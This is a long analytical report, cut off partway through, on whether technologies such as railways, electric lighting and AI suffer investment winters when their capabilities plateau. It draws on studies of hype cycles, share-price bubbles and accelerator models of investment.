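# Do technologies suffer an investment winter when their capabilities plateau? Automobiles, radio, television, nuclear power and AI compared

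## What counts as a plateau and what counts as a winter

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funders of artificial intelligence (AI) cut their spending sharply and serious research slows. Popular histories count two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, investors and researchers have argued about whether a third is coming. The usual argument for one is that AI systems will stop improving, people will lower their expectations, and funding from companies, investors and governments will then collapse.

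If a halt in improvement drives investment away, it should have done so for automobiles, radio, television, railways, telecoms networks, airliners and nuclear power as well as AI. But "plateau" and "winter" each have several meanings, and people switch between them. In a country where nearly every household owns a car, sales are slow, though the cars may be improving as fast as ever. Railway shares can lose value for years while the companies keep laying track. Testing the argument requires definitions narrow enough that a case can fail to meet them.

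### Where the term "AI winter" comes from

The term "AI winter" goes back to a debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the transcript of which was published a year later as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case. Within five years, the American military's Strategic Computing programme would fail to deliver its autonomous vehicles, Japan's government would drop its "fifth generation" computer project, every start-up would fold, and researchers would rename their projects to hide any link with AI. McDermott said that "some" called this condition the AI Winter, a play on nuclear winter. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, even in a milder version.

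Reference works tend to credit other people with the name. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two of the best-known AI researchers of the period. Schank was on the panel but Minsky was not, and McDermott's "some" suggests that the phrase was already in use. The same entry repeats the researcher Daniel Crevier's comparison to a row of dominoes, in which cynicism spreads from AI researchers to the press and then to funding bodies. But Schank told the meeting that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was worried about large companies that had staffed AI groups with people who had hardly worked in AI. He feared that the companies' presidents would lose patience and say so to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

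All of these versions start from expectations that were too high. None requires capabilities to stop rising, since a technology can improve every year and still fall short of what its backers promised. The original worry therefore differs somewhat from the argument people make today, in which the plateau comes first.

The panel also disagreed about whether disappointment leads to cuts at all. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University considered four things a customer might misjudge: the tasks an AI system could do, the training needed to build one, the share of projects that would succeed, and how often a finished system would err. He saw no reason for the customer to give up on the technology in any of these cases. He thought someone who gets a useful tool, even if it is less than they hoped for, learns something about the technology and carries on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's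 research agency, described two outcomes between a continued boom and a winter: a shakeout of companies, and a retrenchment to the situation of four or five years earlier. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University preferred to speak of an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. The people who first discussed the term "winter" in public therefore used it for the most severe outcome, not for an ordinary setback.

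Later writers have used "winter" more loosely, and whether they find one depends on what they count. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, counts members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, years that popular histories place in the depths of the first winter. A few elite laboratories may well have suffered, but membership nearly tripled. A later column in the same magazine uses the word only for the bust that began in the late 1980s. Since this report is about whether investors leave, the relevant measure is money rather than membership.

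### What a general-purpose technology is

Much of the disagreement about AI's prospects is about whether to compare it with a single product, such as the television set, or with something like electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that businesses and households use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three criteria in the mid-1990s. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) applied them to electricity and information technology in the United States. They found that electricity spread more widely and evenly across industries, but that information technology improved more and prompted more invention, and its price fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had.

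Most technologies meet each criterion for a general-purpose technology to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out, so the label settles little by itself. Continued improvement is part of the definition, so a long capability plateau would count against calling AI a general-purpose technology, and we cannot use the label as evidence that AI will not plateau. A slow start in the productivity figures is compatible with eventual success, though an investor who needs a return within ten years may still be disappointed. Growth in American output per hour fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and began to rise only after 1915, when factories ran their machines from separate electric motors and central power grids had spread.

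### Four meanings of "plateau"

A capability plateau is a period of years in which the best available version of a technology stops getting better on the measure its users care about. Whether a technology has plateaued can therefore depend on the measure chosen. An airliner that flies no faster than its predecessor may burn much less fuel per passenger. In AI, a test on which the leading systems already score close to full marks cannot show further gains, so scores may stay flat while the systems improve. Release dates can also mislead. OpenAI released GPT-3 about a year after GPT-2, then took nearly three years to release GPT-4. Judged by the numbered models alone, progress would have seemed to stall, but the company released several improved versions of GPT-3 in between.

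Market saturation is the point at which most likely buyers own the product, so that sales depend on replacement. It does not measure how good the best version on sale is. Saturation is easily confused with a plateau in capability, as electrification shows. Jovanovic and Rousseau use the word "plateau" for the spread of electric power through the United States economy, where net adoption levelled off around 1929. Electricity remained the main source of power in manufacturing for the rest of the century, with no sign of a successor.

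Costs can also stop falling while performance goes on rising, or the other way round. The usual yardstick is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the cost of a unit after a cumulative output of *Q* units is

*C*(*Q*) = *C*(1) × *Q*^(−*b*),

then every doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20%, a unit that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. The rate is negative when cost rises: at −10%, the same unit costs $110 and then $121. It should be noted that the formula runs on output and not on years. An industry that has stopped expanding needs longer and longer for its next doubling, and its costs may then stand still on the calendar even though its learning rate has not changed. A halt in cost reduction can thus be the effect of a fall in building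 as well as its cause. For power plants, analysts usually compare overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant as if it were finished at once, without interest during construction. This keeps a rise in interest rates, or a delay that adds years of interest, from passing for a change in the cost of the plant itself.

The fourth meaning is the most likely to mislead, because it describes success. Gartner, an American consultancy, publishes the "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations rise to a peak after an initial trigger, fall into a trough, then recover and reach a "plateau of productivity". The curve tracks expectations rather than performance, and by the final stage the technology is in ordinary, useful service. A prediction that AI will reach a plateau in Gartner's sense is therefore optimistic.

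### Whether a flat stretch is the end

Textbooks often draw the performance of a technology as an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, then slows again as it approaches a limit. If that is right, a flat stretch late in the technology's life means the limit is near, and investors have good reason to take their money elsewhere.

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four industries, the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis found that the paths of improvement looked more like a staircase than a single S-curve, with long periods of no improvement followed by large jumps. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, which make light by passing a current through a gas, did not improve for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years after they came on the market. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

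Fourteen technologies are too few to tell how often a flat stretch ends in a jump, and lighting became an example because its jump came. The finding still weakens the inference that progress has ended because there has been none for some years. It also means that investors in the middle of a plateau do not know whether a jump will follow. Their response will depend at least as much on what they expect over the next ten years as on what happened in the last five.

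In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) expects any AI plateau to be temporary. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during the plateau, and once researchers found a new approach or funding returned, they could use all the added computing power at once. Progress might then be explosive.

Leicht also treats "plateau" and "AI winter" as nearly the same thing, which makes the argument harder to test. One of the causes Leicht gives for a plateau is financial. Steady gains in capability have required more and more expensive computing power, so if profits fail to appear and the big funders cut back, capabilities may level off *because* the money has gone. In the usual story, the plateau causes the funding cuts. A chart drawn ten years later could look much the same in either case, with flat performance and a drop in spending close by. Only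 the order of events, and what people knew at the time, can distinguish them.

### Four kinds of downturn

Newspapers use "crash", "bust" and "winter" for at least four different events, and a technology can go through one of them without the others.

A share-price crash is a steep fall in the market value of a technology's firms, whatever happens to spending on the technology. Most share trades move money between investors, not into or out of the firm. But a crash makes it harder for firms to raise new capital, which can affect building and research, often after a delay. Strictly, a bubble is a rise and fall in prices that reasonable forecasts of profit do not explain, though commentators often use the word more loosely. "Boom and bust" describes the price movement whatever its cause. Whether a particular episode was a bubble is often disputed. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient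 markets*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that investors in the British railway boom of the 1840s ignored sound evidence that there would be too little traffic. Other economic historians have found that dividends, growth and risk explain the same share-price movements.

A shakeout is a large, lasting fall in the number of firms in an industry, often while its output grows. It hurts the owners and workers of the firms that close, but it may matter little for the technology if the surviving firms are larger and together build more than the whole industry did before. Ohlander, a DARPA official, expected roughly this in 1984. He predicted a shakeout among makers of AI hardware and expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by following rules), but expected government funding to hold up or increase.

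Sales can fall because of buyers' circumstances. In a recession, households put off replacing a car or television that still works, and in a saturated market few first-time buyers are left to make up the difference. Manufacturers may then cut their investment, or they may spend more on new models to give people a reason to replace their old ones.

Of the four events, only a fall in real investment matches what people fear when they speak of an AI winter. Real investment here means gross investment (all spending on new capital, whether to replace what wears out or to expand) plus spending on research and development, adjusted for inflation. An investment winter is a fall of at least half, lasting several years, in yearly real spending on developing or building a technology.

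### How large a fall, and how long

The figure of one half follows a forecast from the spring of 2023, which defined an AI winter as a drop of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI so that anyone could check the result. The forecast put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5% and gave four earlier declines for comparison.

| What fell | Period | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | 2014 to 2015 | 49% |
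| Investment in solar energy | 2011 to 2013 | 24% |
| Venture and other private investment in crypto companies | 2018 to 2019 | 48% |
| Share prices of British railways | 1845 to 1850 | about 60% |

Only the railways pass the threshold, but they do not belong in the same list, because their row records the price of shares in existing companies, while the other three record the money investors put into an activity in a given year. In the 1840s these two quantities moved in opposite directions for a time. According to Odlyzko, speculative excitement peaked in the autumn of 1845, and share prices then slowly fell. Capital spending on British railways kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. Even in 1850, with shareholders in despair, the companies spent more than in any year before 1845. They had sunk so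 much into half-built lines that it seemed better to finish them for a small return than to abandon them for none.

Railway spending did fall after 1847, and that fall is the one to examine for signs of a winter. Approvals of new lines fell much further and would be misleading on their own. Companies needed Parliament's permission before they could force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved 4,538 miles of line in 1846 but only 8 miles in 1850. Those figures suggest that railway building in Britain had almost ended, yet spending on it was still higher than before the boom. When a technology takes years to build, orders fall before spending does, so any comparison of when winters began should use the same measure for each technology.

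The two falls of nearly 50% raise a different problem, because investment recovered after both. Corporate investment in AI fell by 49% in 2015, one point short of the threshold, but few people who worked in the field then would call that year a winter. It came in the middle of the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Yearly totals are volatile because a handful of very large deals can swell one year and make the next look like a collapse. Investment in crypto companies was far above its 2018 level by 2021. The forecast's author later conceded that a 50% drop alone covers more than the word "winter" should. A fall must last several years to count as a winter because a laboratory or supplier can usually get through one bad year on its savings and existing contracts. After four or five, it will have let its people go, and they will have found other work.

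When a technology is rapidly getting cheaper, as computing power is, a drop in spending overstates the drop in what the money buys. Investment in solar energy fell by 24% over two years, but the price of panels was falling too, and the world installed more solar capacity in 2013 than in 2011. Correcting for general inflation does not remove this effect, so it helps to look at physical quantities as well.

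Whether a fall in spending counts as a winter also depends on where it starts. If spending has doubled every year and then halves, it returns to its level a year before the peak, which hardly counts as a winter even if it stays there. A fall from an unusually high peak can meet the threshold and still leave an industry larger than it was before the boom. Ohlander's "retrenchment" of 1984 would have been such a case. The threshold is therefore best read together with the level of spending before the boom.

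### The questions to put to each technology

A technology supports the argument about winters only if the plateau came before the fall in spending and nothing else accounts for the fall. A plateau through which investment held steady counts against it. A collapse of investment in a technology that was still improving shows that winters have other causes, which is worth knowing but does not tell us what a plateau would do. To sort the cases in this way, one has to ask the same four things of each:

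1. Did capability plateau, on the measure that users cared about, and for how long?
2. Did real investment fall by at least half, and did it stay down for several years?
3. Which came first, the plateau or the fall in investment?
4. Could a recession, a war or a change of policy explain the fall on its own?

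## How often new technologies follow a hype cycle or a share-price bubble

People who expect an AI winter often believe that new technologies normally raise too much hope, disappoint, and lose their backers for a time. If most did, one could expect the same of AI without knowing much about it. Researchers have tested this idea on dozens of technologies at once. In one study, based on expectations, only about a fifth of technologies went through the whole sequence. In another, based on share prices, nearly three quarters of the cases had a boom and bust. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

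### Gartner's five stages

Gartner published its first hype cycle in 1995. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the curve's five stages. The first is a "technology trigger", which can be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release, usually before any product is on sale. Start-ups then bring out expensive first products, a few adventurous companies try them, and press coverage climbs to the "peak of inflated expectations". The products' faults then attract bad publicity. In the "trough of disillusionment", some suppliers fail or merge, while the rest keep improving their products. The technology climbs the "slope of enlightenment" as products improve and customers learn what it is good for. The "plateau of productivity" starts when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology and the number of users is growing fastest.

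Their chart plots "Visibility" on the vertical axis against "Maturity" on the horizontal axis. Visibility here means roughly how much attention a technology gets from the press and possible buyers. It has no unit, and each technology has its own scale, so an obscure networking technique at its peak may attract less attention than a famous consumer product. The chart does not show performance or money.

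The trough of the hype cycle is a low point in attention, though it looks like a collapse. Linden and Fenn expected some investors to put money in at that stage, because shares in the suppliers would be cheap.

Linden and Fenn thought that most technologies follow the curve because human reactions to new things do not change, but they allowed for many exceptions. Text messaging skipped both the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they counted AI, go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. "Ghosts" work but never find enough buyers, and some technologies become extinct partway along the curve. A normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the curve and a slow one up to two decades. The model allows so much variation that hardly any single history could refute it, but one can still count how many technologies follow the standard path.

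### How many technologies complete the cycle

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany found no study that reviewed Gartner's old charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It begins with the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had since become so common that nobody remarked on it. "Emergent computing" had disappeared. Speech recognition had looked nearly finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

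In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found incongruities in Gartner's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of a technology's life, and did not insist on keeping the hype cycle itself.

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work by tracing technologies through Gartner's charts over time and adding its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Six in ten of all the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again. Mullany had reached a similar conclusion, calling an "alarming number" of technology trends "flashes in the pan".

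Together the two estimates imply that only about half of technologies enter the trough. If four in ten of those that enter come out again, and these make up a fifth of all technologies, then the share that entered is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or one half. This is rough, because the magazine put a "maybe" in front of the fifth, and a technology might leave the trough without ever reaching wide use. But it does weaken the belief that every successful technology must first disappoint. Cloud computing and social media spread without a bust. The Economist puts solar power in the same group, although investment in it fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2013, so a technology can lose a good deal of investment without being remembered as a bust. The figures also give little reason to see a trough as a sign of coming success. Carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home disappointed after early excitement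 and had not recovered by the time of the count.

These three tests all rely on Gartner's placements, which is a serious weakness. Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs, and according to Linden and Fenn, they judge early-stage technologies more by the amount of hype than by maturity. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based". The analysts can only choose positions on the curve, so a technology whose reputation rose steadily would still get a place somewhere between trigger and plateau. A later reader might take that as evidence that it had passed through the stages in between.

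On its own, that problem would make the cycle look more common than it is, which would strengthen the finding that few technologies complete it. But other features of the data make the cycle look less common. Names drop off the charts for reasons other than failure. "Push technology", which sends information to users without their asking for it, disappeared as a category because other products absorbed it. Part of machine learning merged with statistical methods in the 1990s and came back as "data mining", so anyone following the original label would record a disappearance. A count also has to stop at some date, when a slow technology may still be in the trough. Speech recognition might have been recorded as a failure if the count had stopped ten years after the first chart.

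A technology can also be at different points on the hype cycle in different uses. In 2003 Gartner's analysts thought speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and in the trough of disillusionment on desktop computers. "AI" is a far broader label than speech recognition, so a claim that AI as a whole is at some point on the curve means little until one knows which product and customers it refers to.

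### Generative AI in the trough

In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) in the trough of disillusionment. Investment would fall in a winter, but Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025) refers to "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI". On 1 October 2026, Gartner (2026) wrote that AI investment "remains strong", though the benefits were uneven.

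Customers were disappointed with AI but were still buying it. Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak controls. According to the same document, 17% of organisations had deployed such agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. Customers' main concerns about generative AI had also shifted from what the models could do to reliability and financial return.

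"Strong" is imprecise, and a year is too short to rule out a later fall in investment. Still, a place in the trough did not mean that investment had halved, and it would be a mistake to infer such a fall from a technology's position on future charts.

### What makes a share-price bubble likely

Share prices can at least be measured, and some records go back two centuries, but it is hard to choose which technologies to study. Historians of speculation tend to start from famous crashes and look for what they had in common. A list of crashes doesn't show whether the same conditions were also present in many cases where no crash followed.

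In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) included technologies that had no bubble. They drew on earlier research into long waves of economic growth to choose 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, and read the history and press coverage of each. They found no speculation at all in some of the 58, including insulin, despite its dramatic effects on children's health. They then tested their explanation of bubbles on 30 later technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

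They identified four factors that make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about who will profit from an innovation, and how. When electric lighting arrived, nobody knew whether the profits would come from selling bulbs or selling current, and there was no meter to charge for current. By contrast, once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, investors knew which company would profit from the telephone.

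A share-price bubble also requires "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on the technology, and outsiders must be able to buy their shares. Shares in a large firm that makes a hundred products give speculators little exposure to its newest one, however good it is.

The remaining two factors are a persuasive narrative, which aligns buyers' beliefs, and novice investors, who supply much of the demand. It was easier to tell a persuasive story about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation-related companies offered shares to the public. Novice investors may be new to shares, or experienced in another market and too confident that its lessons carry over. Products that the public can see and use attract them because it is tempting to think that understanding a product means understanding the business.

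How fast a technology is improving counts only as one source of uncertainty, alongside doubts about competitors, regulation, demand and how to make money.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" if many novices were buying at the time and there was an identifiable story. But novices and stories are also two of their four causes of bubbles, so the link between those causes and bubbles is to some extent true by definition. It is more informative to compare technologies that had a boom and bust of any kind with technologies that did not. That comparison must still allow for some shares being more volatile than others. A price swing that would be remarkable for an electricity utility may be ordinary for a start-up with an untried product, so Goldfarb and Kirsch require a larger swing before they treat the start-up's shares as suspicious.

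### Arc lighting in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch's best illustration compares one technology across different share markets. On 29 April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which give light by passing a current across the gap between two rods. The newspapers marvelled, and people began to call electric lighting inevitable, but it was still unclear how anyone would profit from it. In Goldfarb and Kirsch's terms, Cleveland had the story, the uncertainty and a pure play, the Brush Electric Company.

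No bubble formed in lighting shares in Cleveland, where few investors were novices. Local businessmen financed Brush's company through personal connections and seem to have wanted income from their shares more than a quick sale. Before the city opened a stock exchange in 1900, its newspapers quoted prices for only two of the firms in Brush's circle. Promoters made perhaps forty attempts to raise money for dubious lighting companies there, but there is little sign that they raised much.

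In London, the Anglo-American Brush company set out to sell the same system to the British, and a series of "little Brushes" followed, each with its own territory. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, Anglo-American Brush's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

The London Stock Exchange made speculation easy. Traders settled their accounts only once a fortnight, so a speculator could buy shares without having the money and hope to sell before payment fell due. In New York, payment was due the next day. London also charged lower commissions and listed small companies that New York would have turned away. British journalists wrote about the lamps, the shares and how easy it was to invest.

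The lamps were the same in both cities, so a difference in capability cannot explain the difference in outcome. This counts against treating a crash as evidence of a technology's worth. However, Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against relying heavily on a single pair of cases, and the two cities differed in more than their stock exchanges.

The aftermath in Britain looks more like a winter. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that held back electric lighting. London still lacked it well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it, and British firms lost years in which they could have learned by building. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the bubble for all this. But the gas companies had good reason to want such a law whether or not shares had crashed, so the law alone may account for much of the delay.

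### Why one study finds bubbles in 73% of cases

Goldfarb and Kirsch mainly studied causes. The usual source for how often bubbles occur is *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018). They tracked the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations that came to market between 1825 and 2000, and found a bubble in 73% of cases, or about 37 innovations. They used statistical tests to identify bubbles. In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu complained that earlier researchers had mostly judged price movements with hindsight.

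The bubbles were larger when an innovation was radical, when the public had heard a lot about it, and when other companies could build on it, as app makers have built on smartphones. The firms usually raised new capital by selling shares while prices were high, and the bigger the bubble, the more they raised. From the start of the bubble to its end, their shares still outperformed the market, which suggests that the innovations kept some value after the excitement faded. Investors who bought at the peak did not get that return.

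The 73% figure comes from a sample of major innovations only, so it is not the chance that a new technology will have a bubble. People can usually tell which innovations are major only some time afterwards, and an invention that drew a little money and disappeared would not be in the sample. What counts as major is also a matter of choice. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, used just 16 "epochal" innovations in the United States and Britain.

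The test also needs a company with a share price. As a hypothetical example, if listed companies brought 50 of 100 important technologies to market, and 36 of those 50 went through a boom and bust, the rate would be 72% among technologies sold by listed companies but 36% among all the technologies. Goldfarb and Kirsch included innovations that nobody could speculate in because they wanted to know when bubbles fail to appear, so their rate should be lower even if both teams judged every price chart the same way.

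Researchers also differ on what counts as a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch collected American Bell Telephone's share prices from old Boston newspapers. The price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later settled between $200 and $230. Sorescu and colleagues define a bubble as a rapid increase and subsequent decline, so Bell appears to have had one. Goldfarb and Kirsch would want evidence that investors were being foolish. Bell's patents were in dispute in court for most of this time, which gave sensible investors reason to change their minds about the company's value. Goldfarb and Kirsch end by asking the reader whether to call it a bubble.

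Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) use a stricter rule in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. In studying the market as a whole, they count a boom as a bubble only if the crash wipes out the entire preceding gain. By that rule, they find bubbles "extremely rare". Bell's shares would have had to fall another five dollars to qualify. Few people would dispute that RCA, the American radio company whose shares collapsed after 1929, was a bubble, but whether less clear cases count depends on the definition, and so does the overall rate.

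### What AI's score of 8 can predict

Goldfarb and Kirsch's framework can be turned into a score from 0 to 8, and in 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8. Several facts support that score. Investors disagree about whether the makers of models, the makers of chips or the businesses that use them will keep the profits. Many people speak of AI's triumph as inevitable. The public uses the products every day. Small investors gained another pure-play AI stock when the developer Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

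A high score means that conditions favour a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch state that their factors raise the odds of a bubble, but one may fail to form when all the factors are present and may form when few are. They devote part of a chapter to technologies that should have had a bubble according to their theory but did not. Because 8 is the maximum, AI's score would not rise if AI shares became still more speculative.

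It gives no date either. In a 2019 interview for Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb already thought a bubble was forming in machine learning, and mentioned self-driving cars as an example. An investor who sold in response would have left about three years before ChatGPT. The warning may yet prove right about AI shares in general, but one that can be six or more years early is of limited use to someone deciding what to do this year.

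In the same interview Goldfarb said that bubbles burst when events settle the uncertainty and the story becomes untenable. For internet shops this happened after Christmas 1999, when some of them learned from the season's results that they could not sell and deliver goods online at a profit. A capability plateau could matter for AI in this way, because the story of ever more capable systems would be hard to keep up if models stopped getting better. But investors might lose faith just as quickly, and the score of 8 would be the same, if models kept improving and fierce competition kept prices too low for anyone to earn much.

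It also has no bearing on whether the technology will succeed. London eventually adopted electric lighting despite an earlier bubble in it.

### Crash odds after a steep rise

Another approach is to study any industry whose share prices have risen sharply, whether or not a new technology was involved. An investor could use this approach at the time, without knowing what happened later. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, has long denied that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tests his claim using American share prices from 1926 to 2014, divided into 48 industries.

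Greenwood and colleagues looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled over two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude mere recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. Of the 40 episodes they found, 21 ended in a crash, meaning that prices fell by 40% or more at some point within the next two years. They repeated the exercise with smaller and larger rises, and Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles* (2017) gives the figure from their research for an ordinary period, for comparison.

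| Industry's gain over the market in the past two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen period since 1928 | 14% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Selling after a doubling would have brought no gain on average, because returns over the following two years were about the same as the market's. Almost half of the industries did not crash. Shares in health companies, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, and then rose by over 65% a year for another three years. When an industry did crash, prices first kept rising for six months on average, gaining another 30%.

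Some warning signs helped to distinguish the booms that ended in a crash from those that did not. Before a crash, prices had become more volatile and had risen more abruptly, companies had issued more new shares, and newer firms' shares had outperformed those of older firms. Sales growth did not help to distinguish the two groups in the American data. Greenwood and colleagues included it as a rough measure of how the underlying businesses were doing, and it is the closest their study comes to checking whether growth in the business lay behind a boom.

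Some of the forty episodes also overlap, so they provide less evidence than forty independent ones would. Four of them (software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment) were part of the same boom in technology shares in the late 1990s. The 80% in the bottom row of the table must be based on even fewer episodes. The authors adjusted their statistics for the overlap and found that steep rises also preceded crashes in other countries between 1985 and 2014.

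Goetzmann and colleagues have since extended the analysis to 2024 and repeated it on industry records from 1871 to 1938, which contain another 52 booms. They too found that prices did not, on average, collapse after a boom. But the two groups interpret the higher risk of a crash differently. Greenwood and colleagues found that a further large gain became less likely after a very steep rise, so the overall outlook worsened. Goetzmann and colleagues, who looked at industries whose prices had doubled within a year, found that a second boom also became more likely. They therefore see such industries as volatile, with large moves possible in either direction.

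Either way, if AI shares rose steeply, the odds of a crash would be roughly even, which is good reason to prepare for one. But the rise would be poor evidence that AI shares would do worse than others on average. A crash could also come from outside the industry, without any halt in technical progress. The 21 include coal companies, for example, whose shares soared in 2006 and 2007 and collapsed with almost everything else in 2008.

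None of these researchers recorded whether a technology was still improving when its reputation or share price fell, or how much companies then spent on developing and building it. Sorescu and colleagues came closest, by measuring the capital that firms raised during a bubble. But firms can raise money without spending it on the new technology, and a winter would show up in their spending after the bubble had burst.

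## How a plateau could make investment fall

Firms can keep building a technology after its share prices and reputation collapse, so a capability plateau causes an investment winter only if it makes firms spend less. This could happen in at least four ways. Investors may have paid in advance for improvements that do not arrive. Firms may no longer need to expand. Lenders may stop funding firms that cannot cover their own costs. If building stops for long enough, suppliers and skilled workers may leave the industry, which makes it expensive to start again. All four can also happen while a technology is still improving, and a plateau need not cause any of them.

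### Disappointed expectations

The most familiar explanation is that investors fund a technology for what they expect it to become. If it stops improving, they cancel the plans that depended on further improvement.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer firms' expectations from their spending in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. If these firms expect to at least break even on their last dollar of investment, AI has to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending projected through 2027. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years.

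In the simplest version of their model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to

*z* × [1 − *p* + *p* × *m*^(1 − *α*)]^(1/(1 − *α*)),

where *z* is AI's present productivity, *p* the chance of another jump in the coming year, *m* the size of the jump and *α* the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose *p* is 50%, *m* is 2.7 and *α* is one third, a common textbook value. Firms then want about 78% more capital than they would if they expected no jump. If they became certain that AI would not improve again, they would find themselves with far too much, and would want 44% less. With a quarter of the equipment wearing out each year, they could buy nothing for about two years. This is only an illustration, because real firms cannot adjust at once, and Wachter and Wachter add the costs of adjustment in their fuller model.

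By the same formula, the remaining 56% of the capital is worth keeping for what AI can already do, and firms would keep replacing it as it wore out. Disappointment therefore does limited damage if existing uses are already profitable, because a halt in improvement ends the expansion but gives nobody a reason to abandon the technology. John McDermott made much the same argument in 1984, when he expected customers with a useful tool to keep using it.

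Outsiders can't easily tell how much spending depends on expected improvements in AI. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, all the growth in capital investment among American public companies since 2024 came from firms that were positive about AI. Investment by the others shrank slightly. But a company that already had plenty of orders for AI services would also sound positive, so the pattern could reflect present demand instead of expected improvement.

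Expectations can also be disappointed without a plateau, and a plateau that investors had foreseen would disappoint nobody.

### The accelerator

Investment can fall even when everything has gone as investors expected. Firms buy equipment to replace what wears out and to serve growing demand. When demand stops growing, they need only the replacements, so they buy less equipment even if their own sales are at a record high. Economists call this effect the accelerator, and *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (Clark, 1917) is an early statement of it.

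A critical essay on the idea, published in the Mises Institute's *On Freedom and Free Enterprise* (1956), starts from a typical example in which 1,000 machines make 500,000 units of a product a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, their makers sell 100 replacements a year. If demand for the product rises by 10%, the factories need 1,100 machines, and orders double to 200. If demand then stays at its new level, orders drop to 110. The machine makers lose almost half their sales even though the factories' sales haven't fallen.

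The general formula follows from how capital accumulates. Next year's capital is whatever survives of this year's capital *K* plus gross investment *I*, or (1 − *d*)*K* + *I*, where *d* is the share that wears out. If capital has to grow at a rate *g* to keep up with demand, next year's capital must also equal (1 + *g*)*K*. Therefore

*I* = (*g* + *d*) × *K*.

When growth stops, investment drops to *d* × *K*, a fall of *g*/(*g* + *d*). The fall is more than half whenever *g* is greater than *d*. If growth only slows, from *g*₁ to *g*₂, the fall is (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/(*g*₁ + *d*).

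| Growth before | Growth after | Share wearing out each year | Investment before, as a share of capital | Investment after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 125% | 25% | 80% |
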